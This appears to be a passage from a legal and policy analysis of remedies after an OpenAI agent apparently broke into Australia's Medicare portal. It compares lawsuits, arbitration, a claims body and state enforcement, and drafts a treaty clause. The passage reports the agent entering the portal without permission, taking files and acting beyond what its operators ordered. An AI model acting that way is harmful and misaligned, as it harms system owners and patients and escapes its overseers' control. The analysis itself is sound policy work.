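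OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted more facts before telling those affected, and had learned to notify them sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

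Australia complained to Altman, set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. It plans independent tests of models, compulsory incident reporting and a safety regulator that could impose significant penalties. It will also consider making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct (Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that giving notice was currently at their discretion (CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

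#### What Australia could claim

Australia would have a weak case against the United States. OpenAI's test was not an act of the American government, so Australia would have to show that US officials had failed to take reasonable care. The Hugging Face attack, which would have warned them, happened in July, after the Medicare breach. OpenAI's own staff had seen agents misusing the internet in late May, but there is no public evidence that federal officials knew. Even if Australia proved its case, it would probably receive only the cost of the investigation and repairs, and perhaps a formal apology. OpenAI has already apologized to it. Australia would also have to raise the dispute with its most important military ally.

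Australia, as the owner of a hacked computer, could instead sue OpenAI in California, since American courts generally let friendly foreign governments bring ordinary civil claims. OpenAI's email would make it easy to prove which company's agent entered the portal. Proving intent would be difficult, as it would be for the freight company. If Australian staff spent 2,000 hours on the incident at A$100 an hour, the loss would be A$200,000, enough for a claim but perhaps less than the legal fees. An injunction controlling OpenAI's tests might be more valuable than damages. Press reports up to the start of December mention no such lawsuit.

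Criminal law has not produced a quicker answer. According to HeadTopics, the Australian Federal Police said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The same article says the agent broke no current law, but the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), says it is unclear whether it did. A lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) said that an agent can't legally have intent or knowledge, so a prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company behind it did. That would be very difficult if the agent did something its operator had neither ordered nor foreseen.

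A treaty requiring notice would have greatly strengthened Australia's position. Under the rule proposed earlier, a developer must warn the owner of an outside system within three days of having good reason to suspect a break-in. Even if that period had started only on 12 August, the warning would have been due on 15 August, and OpenAI would have been 26 days late. Australia could have proved this from two dates without investigating how the agent worked.

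#### What a patient could claim

On the published facts, no patient has a claim, because there is no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. The Associated Press reports that the files it took have since become public, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Marles calling the impact "relatively minor". An Australian who worries about what the agent might have found is in much the same position as an American who faces only a general risk from AI.

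Suppose the agent had entered a different database and copied a patient's psychiatric history. Since June 2025, Australians have been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy without proving financial loss, but they have to show that the invasion was intentional or reckless, not merely careless. OpenAI's late notice would not prove recklessness, since it came after the break-in. The warnings in late May might help, if the patient could get the records. The patient could also complain to Australia's privacy regulator that Services Australia had not protected the database properly.

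The patient could sue in California, but would need an American lawyer and a claim under the law the judge chose to apply. An Australian judgment would be easier to obtain, and easier to collect if OpenAI had enough assets in Australia. In either country, the patient would depend heavily on OpenAI to reveal the breach and find the evidence. No individual claimant could pay for a search as large as OpenAI's. The week before the parliamentary hearing, the company said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review about 50 petabytes of data for possible incidents of this kind, Information Age reports.

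Australia could take up the patient's case with the United States, but it would face the same problems as with its own claim. A claims body would help the patient much more. If it paid A$5,000 for the exposure of a psychiatric record, the patient would need to show only that the record was among the copied files. The developer could then dispute its responsibility with the claims body rather than the patient.

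### The routes compared

| | Private lawsuit | Arbitration under an agreement | Claims body created by states | Enforcement between states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides to act | The victim | The victim, if the agreement allows it | States create it, then victims or their governments file claims | A government |
| Speed | Often several years, longer if the victim must enforce a judgment abroad | Usually faster than a lawsuit with appeals | Slow to create, but fast for small standard claims | A protest takes days, but compensation can take decades |
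| Access to evidence | Strong in American courts once a case survives dismissal | Depends on the agreement and the developer's cooperation | Can be strong if its rules require developers to keep and disclose logs | Intelligence and diplomacy, with inspections only if a treaty allows them |
| Money for victims | Possibly the full loss, after legal costs | Possibly the full loss, and easier to collect abroad | Often fixed or reduced sums, but from money set aside | Paid to the government, which may keep it |
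| Power to stop conduct | Injunction, most useful from a court in the developer's country | An order, if the agreement permits one | Usually none | Sanctions, trade restrictions or orders under a treaty |
| Reach over state projects | Poor, because foreign states usually have immunity | Only if the state has agreed | Only if the state has agreed or the Security Council imposes it | The best of the four, though powerful states can resist |
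| Political risk | Low for the victim's government | Low | High during negotiations, lower for each claim | High, because each claim may affect other relations |

No route is best by every criterion. A lawsuit in California might be the freight company's best choice today, while a claims body would be better for a million people with small losses. Neither would do much about a dangerous model in a military laboratory.

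### States police the rules and victims claim the money

A combined scheme could give each job to whoever is better placed to do it. Governments would set the safety rules, inspect laboratories and stop dangerous tests. Victims would claim compensation from a common body, without needing a minister to take up their cases.

The scheme could start without the United States. Australia plans to apply its standards to every leading AI company that wants to operate there. A group of countries could do the same jointly and require each developer to pay into a security account before selling in any of them. Five developers paying $200 million each would provide $1 billion, the size of Iran's original deposit. A small country could not easily demand this alone, because a developer might leave.

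The participating countries could adopt a clause such as:

> Anyone in a member country who suffers a loss because an AI model entered a computer system without permission may file a claim directly with the Claims Commission. A government may file for its citizens free of charge but may not withdraw or waive their claims. The Commission will pay approved claims from the security account and recover the money from the developer responsible. If the account falls below $500 million, the developers will restore it to $1 billion within 60 days. A developer that does not pay its share may not sell new services in member countries until it does. Member governments will give the Commission the findings of their inspections. No investor may seek damages in arbitration for an AI safety measure that applies equally to domestic and foreign developers.

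The ban on new sales addresses the weakness in the Iranian account, where nothing happened automatically when the replenishments stopped. The duty to share inspection findings would help victims who can't investigate a foreign laboratory themselves. A victim could still choose a court instead of the Commission, but could not collect twice for the same loss. The arbitration clause would bind only the countries that signed it. They would also have to change their existing treaties with other countries, or a developer could sue through a subsidiary in one of those countries.

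Government action should not delay a victim's claim. If Australia and the United States were negotiating over a developer's tests, the Commission should still be able to pay the freight company. Officials should also be free to stop a test before the Commission has decided who caused a loss, because disconnecting a machine for a week requires much less evidence than awarding millions of dollars.

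Market access is a limited source of power. The United States might treat the deposit as a tax on its companies and respond with tariffs. That risk would be smaller if each developer's deposit depended on its safety record and the same rules applied to developers from every country. A foreign army, or a developer with no customers in the member countries, could ignore the Commission. The account could still pay victims of an attack involving either, but only governments would have a realistic chance of preventing further attacks.
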